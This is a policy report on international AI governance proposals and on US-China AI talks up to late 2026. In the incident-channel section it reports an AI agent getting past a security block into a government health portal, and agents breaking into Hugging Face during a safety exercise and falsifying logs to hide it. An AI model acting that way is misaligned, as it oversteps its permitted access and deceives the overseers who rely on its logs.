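Many people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a public research centre that would give scientists more computing power than their universities can afford. If the centre copied CERN's rules, each member state would have one vote, most researchers would be visitors, and the results would be public. Companies could continue their own work as before.

In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", large data centres where European companies and scientists could train models. She described the partnership behind them as akin to a CERN for AI. This more commercial plan would help Europe compete, but it would not restrict anyone's AI development or bring rival powers together.

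Other proposals would give one laboratory a monopoly. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.) The paper cites CERN as a precedent because CERN has exclusive control of its largest machines, but other countries can still build a bigger collider.

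MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was one of the most advanced models at the time. It would try to redesign them so that researchers could understand and limit what they do, and would build more capable models only after proving these safe. Its first products would be narrow tools for science and medicine, which it would share with all members.

Governments would ban training runs above a set size outside MAGIC, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

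*Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as a way to put powerful AI under democratic oversight. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain how MAGIC's members would vote, so it is unclear who would decide that a model was safe enough to release.

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies set up a pilot project with companies, gradually increase its funding, and bring other leading projects into it before seeking agreements with adversaries. He expects cost to drive cooperation, since by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. That forecast would be wrong if developers found much cheaper ways to train models.

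### The satellite consortium as a model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on a commercial project rather than a scientific one. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to run a global satellite network. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Members shared profits and technical information, and at first could not set up their own regional networks.

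Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and guaranteed it a majority. For important decisions it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it also needed some European votes. If the members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead without Europe. In practice most decisions were unanimous. New rules in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

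Intelsat reached every inhabited continent within five years, but the Soviet Union set up a rival system in 1971. Intelsat shows how a dominant country can share some control with its allies, which is easier than sharing it with an adversary.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This might speed up AI development, which Forethought accepts because a large lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments.

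| | Baruch Plan (1946) | MAGIC (2023) | Intelsat for AGI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Worldwide, through the UN | Open to all states; the US and China might lead | Nine founders; others may join |
| Voting | No veto over penalties | Not specified | By investment, with 52% for the US |
| Staff | International where possible | Vetted experts from many countries | Companies under contract |
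| Security | US discloses its secrets in stages | Isolated network, separate teams, monitoring of staff | Encrypted weights and kill switches |
| Ownership | The authority owns the bomb material it produces | Members share the benefits | The project owns the models; investors share profits |
| Work outside | Dangerous activities banned | Training above about 10²⁴ FLOP banned | Members need approval above 10²⁷ FLOP |

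### A monopoly still needs inspectors

Baruch expected a monopoly to make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant outside the authority would be a clear warning. A joint AI laboratory would lose much of this advantage, because inspectors would still have to check the legal chips outside the laboratory for forbidden training runs.

Chip operators would need very good records to show that they had kept to MAGIC's limit. To rule out a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator of 10,000 H100s would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time over a year. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that countries would need no extra monitoring at home because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. That tracking doesn't cover a company or an army that owns its chips, and a government could order its cloud companies to lie. Hausenloy and colleagues do suggest a register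 of chips and tighter control of the supply chain.

Undeclared sites would also remain a problem. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide a data centre, such as putting it inside a power station, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or buying its chips through shell companies. The joint laboratory would have no special access to such sites unless a treaty also gave it inspectors.

The laboratory's researchers could, however, help those inspectors do their work better. The 1946 consultants thought a body that only inspected would always learn about new methods too slowly. Engineers at a joint laboratory would train advanced models themselves, so they might realise early that, for instance, it had become possible to train one model across scattered sites despite slow links between them. Sharing the results with members would also give them less reason to cheat.

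### Keeping secrets from the members

A monopoly laboratory could not publish its weights the way CERN publishes its results. MAGIC would release only products it had checked for safety, and might keep some research even from scientists in member states. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that a method for making small models safer and more capable could also make the largest existing models more powerful. Intelsat for AGI would keep its weights secret and sell access to its models.

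Model weights would be hard to protect even without rivals on the staff. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, so none could reliably stop criminal groups or its own insiders from stealing weights. Protection against the most capable governments requires the fifth level.

MAGIC would separate its researchers into teams that know little of each other's work, and would monitor their private lives. Researchers could go to prison for revealing secrets and could not do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. But the Soviet Union had spies in the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and its first bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design.

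A ban on similar work would also do little to stop a scientist whose own government wanted to break it. Wang Ganchang went from open research at Dubna to China's nuclear weapons programme within months. MAGIC could exclude most countries from its most sensitive research while asking them to obey the ban and offering them a share of the benefits. Some small countries might accept this, but China and the United States would probably each refuse to be excluded from work the other could see.

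### Who would control the laboratory

Putting the most powerful AI in one place could give enormous power to whoever controls that place. Forethought replies that the likely alternative is worse, because one country might build AGI alone and use it to dominate the others.

But its proposal leaves the United States with much of the control. With 52% of the votes, it could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these, because the others together have only 48%.

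The United States might even have two-thirds of the votes by itself. Companies could buy some of the 23% of shares set aside for later members, but company shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of them and only the remaining shares counted, the American share of the vote would be

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%

The requirement for six founders would then be the only voting rule that stopped the United States from deciding everything, but the proposal's draft treaty leaves it out.

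Forethought also proposes physical protections. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand could stop the project despite having too few votes to block it.

The weights would also stay encrypted unless six founders agreed to unlock them. One standard method hides the key in a polynomial of degree five and gives each founder one point on it. Any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, while five can learn nothing about it. This protects stored copies, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to extract them.

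Centralisation could also slow safety research, since independent groups would no longer try different approaches. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though several sites would be harder to secure than one.

### A joint laboratory for verification equipment

The United States and China could share a much smaller laboratory that only develops and tests equipment for verification. Engineers from both countries would build network taps, power sensors and seals, then try to defeat them. Each government could employ its own team and withdraw it at any time. The laboratory could test the equipment on published models, so it would not need anyone's secret weights. It would also not require a ban on AI development elsewhere, so nobody would have to search for violations.

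The joint work would still teach each side how to attack the equipment. Good designs should allow for this by keeping only the cryptographic keys secret, so that knowing how a device works isn't enough to defeat it. A more serious danger is that one team might find a flaw and hide it to use later. Inviting independent researchers to attack the same devices would make such concealment less likely to succeed.

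The American and Soviet governments tested verification methods together in 1988 to support a treaty they already had in mind. The United States and China have no comparable AI treaty, and their renewed science agreement doesn't cover AI, so they would need a separate agreement to set up the laboratory.

States could start preparing to verify limits on AI development before they agree on any. Harack and colleagues consider five years of preparation necessary, so if states waited for a treaty before starting, they might be unable to verify it for its first five years.

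## What governments have set up by the end of 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had promised to keep talking about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They had not announced inspections, any other form of verification, or a joint staff. War on the Rocks (2026) describes their September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals communicate and avoid misunderstandings. The agreement does not restrict either country's AI development. Several governments run institutes that test AI models, but the institutes have no right to enter another country's data centres.

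### Geneva and the two-year gap

After a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

The two delegations were poorly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

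In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed two months later. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. ABACC, which has its own secretariat, has outlasted many changes of government in Brazil and Argentina.

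Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the two countries as leading AI powers that needed to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Officials did not meet again until more than two years after Geneva, a gap Xiao found remarkable given how fast AI had developed in the meantime (2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

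### The agreement of September 2026

On 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived for a state visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, and described them as part of wider trade talks.

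Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical texts that the two governments published. In them, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", to meet again in or by November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls them the AI Dialogue.

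*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". An international secretariat with a right to inspect American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position. Mutual inspections by the two governments might be easier to defend, though nobody in the administration has proposed them.

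Accounts differ on whether the channel is working. In early October, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) quoted Kevin Rudd, the Asia Society's global chair, as saying he understood it was already running. But on 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two countries still had to settle the details. Both accounts could be right if officials can already reach each other but have not agreed on when they must do so.

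### What the incident channel would have to carry

Experts interviewed by VOA, the American international broadcaster, gave examples of incidents that might justify a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

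A government can only warn another about an incident it knows about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data got past a security block and into an Australian government health portal. CCTV News reports that OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told Australia by email on 10 September. If the agent had entered a Chinese system instead, a hotline between the US and Chinese governments would have been no use for most of that time. Triolo therefore thinks that each country first needs to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job.

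Incident records may also be unreliable. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Inspectors who rely on a data centre's logs would have to guard against tampering by the operator and by an AI system acting without the operator's knowledge.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, has discussed the idea of a "red phone" between the two countries. The name comes from the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, which was actually an encrypted telegraph link. More than five decades later, in October 2016, President Obama used it to warn President Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks.

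The hotline also led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries agreed to create in 1987. The centers came closer to verification, later carrying New START's notifications. An AI channel could likewise one day carry declarations of chips or announcements of large training runs. But either side can stop sending data. The year it suspended New START, Russia also stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures.

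The need for secrecy could weaken the AI channel well before that. A government that warns its rival about an attack reveals what it has detected and perhaps how. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

### What happened in Shenzhen

In November, shortly before leaving for China, Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and said they were setting up the direct channel for warnings.

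The exchange of testing methods is the part most relevant to verification. If a treaty banned models with certain dangerous abilities, both countries would need to agree on how to test for those abilities. But comparing methods would not give either country access to the other's unreleased models.

Bessent also said the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether their officials held the separate exchange both governments had promised for that month.

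Most of what is known about the result comes from remarks that Trump and Bessent made to the press:

- On 19 November Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal limits on AI. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.
- The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".
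- That same day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The announcement of guardrails was a change for Trump, who had rejected them in public in September while officials were discussing them with China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more cautious than the American ones. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control.

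The US and Chinese leaders' understanding on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would first have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

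Even with clear definitions, this promise would be much harder to verify than a count of chips. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within two seconds takes part in the decision but has little control over it. The evidence would be in military command records, which neither country would want to show the other.

CNN reported, in a story retold by CCTV News, that an American military AI system wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces prepared to board the ship but stopped after an officer looked into the report on the cargo and found that an analyst had used a chatbot to produce it. A rule requiring only that a human approve the boarding would not have prevented the mistake unless that person also questioned the evidence, so inspectors would need to see whether the evidence is checked as well as whether a human gives approval.

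### Chips stayed outside the talks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. China objected. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China was ordering very few of them while it tried to develop its own chips.

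American sales records could help inspectors check a Chinese declaration, but only for American chips. The more China relies on its own chip factories, the more inspectors would need access to them.

Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. That would rule out Plan A's idea of placing American data centres in Mongolia.

### Auditors and evaluators inside American companies

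American AI companies have accepted some outside checks at home. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal oversight of their models. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) report that the companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines.

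| Deadline | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up internal teams and hire outside auditors |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan for technical controls that monitor models, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to hold meetings of independent board committees to review compliance |

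The companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They also agreed that auditors need common standards.

Unlike an international inspector, a company's auditor has the company as a client and checks whether its controls work. The accord gives China no access to the auditor's findings, but it could make a later agreement easier to carry out, because companies would already have standardized records and staff used to showing them to outsiders.

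Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September, when they pledged to let evaluators from outside organisations work inside their companies. An evaluator who is there while a model is being trained can notice problems that a test just before release would miss, and can learn about models the company never releases.

Whether these evaluators would reassure a rival government depends on the terms of their access. Foreign officials have little reason to trust the evaluators' silence if a company can end their access or stop them from publishing. But a company may keep evaluators away from its most valuable work if they can publish whatever they learn. With an information barrier, evaluators could publish an agreed yes-or-no result and keep the evidence private. The company would still have to trust their discretion, because an evaluator who walks around a laboratory and talks to its staff learns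 far more than an information-barrier device would show.

### The institutes that test models

Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Under voluntary agreements, developers have given both institutes access to some models before release. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

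Government testers can also study a rival country's models without its permission if the developer publishes the weights. In 2025 the American centre did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This resembles satellite monitoring in arms control, where each side can examine whatever the other leaves in view. But a state that wanted to break an agreement would not publish the forbidden model.

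In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Its members have run joint tests to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. An inspectorate would need that work, since a state accused of releasing a dangerous model would question the test.

China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several universities and research institutes launched in February 2025. It represents Chinese researchers in discussions abroad but has only a limited role in testing. American testers who wanted to compare methods with China would therefore have to work with several Chinese organisations.

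The United Nations General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI and report on it each year, but their mandate excludes military uses. The panel could help governments agree on facts, such as how quickly training methods are improving, but it has no power to collect evidence from a state or a company.

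China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal emphasises shared development and help for poorer countries, and the organization is not intended to inspect the most advanced developers.

| Body | Who does the work | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | Government staff | Models that developers share or publish |
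| International network | Staff of the members' institutes | Models they agree to test together |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Chinese universities and research institutes | Limited testing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Existing research |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Outside auditors hired by the companies | The companies' models and safety controls |

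The British and American institutes have the most relevant skills, but their staff work for two allied governments, and China would probably treat them like any other foreign officials. The institutes could supply staff for an American inspection team or train people for an international secretariat.

### How far each side wants to go

OpenAI supports a body like the IAEA, led by the United States and including China. The proposal goes well beyond anything the two governments have agreed to. Its main difficulty is that China would have to accept inspections from an organisation led by its rival. The United States would object to a Chinese-led inspectorate in Shanghai for the same reason.

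Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, opposes global control of AI, but inspection doesn't necessarily require control. The IAEA inspects nuclear material in countries that run their own reactors and make their own energy policy.

Most experts who follow the US–China talks expect much less. Researchers at Brookings want technical exchanges rather than arms control, and they say even those exchanges have to address questions such as who takes part, how to treat models with published weights, and whether to discuss chip exports. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

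War on the Rocks gives further reasons to doubt that either government will accept limits soon. Cheating would be hard to detect, both countries want to hide what their systems can do, and neither knows how large a military advantage AI will bring. Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to fail under similar conditions.

A 2026 survey by Jay Kimmel suggests similar pessimism among former government officials, who rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. But Kimmel's two groups had seven and six members. In a group of seven, one person changing an answer by 50 percentage points moves the average by about seven points, so the survey is very weak evidence of what officials in general believe.

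Chinese researchers also tend to favour narrow steps, such as comparing safety tests, running exercises based on imagined incidents, and agreeing on terms. Some suspect American motives. Cui Fan, a trade expert in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want both countries to manage the risks while the United States keeps its lead (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, Global Times, 2026). China resists joint limits on nuclear weapons on similar grounds, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. It could likewise object to an AI limit that left the United States with most of the world's chips.

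American politicians are divided over AI regulation. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A future administration could therefore seek much stricter rules than this one. It could also abandon the dialogue, just as the Geneva channel ended with the last change of administration.

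The United States and China have also held preliminary talks about visits to nuclear sites. Like the presidential tours in Brazil and Argentina, a guided visit would verify almost nothing by itself. But to arrange one, officials would have to settle who may come, what they may see and what the hosts may cover up, and they would face the same questions at an AI data centre.
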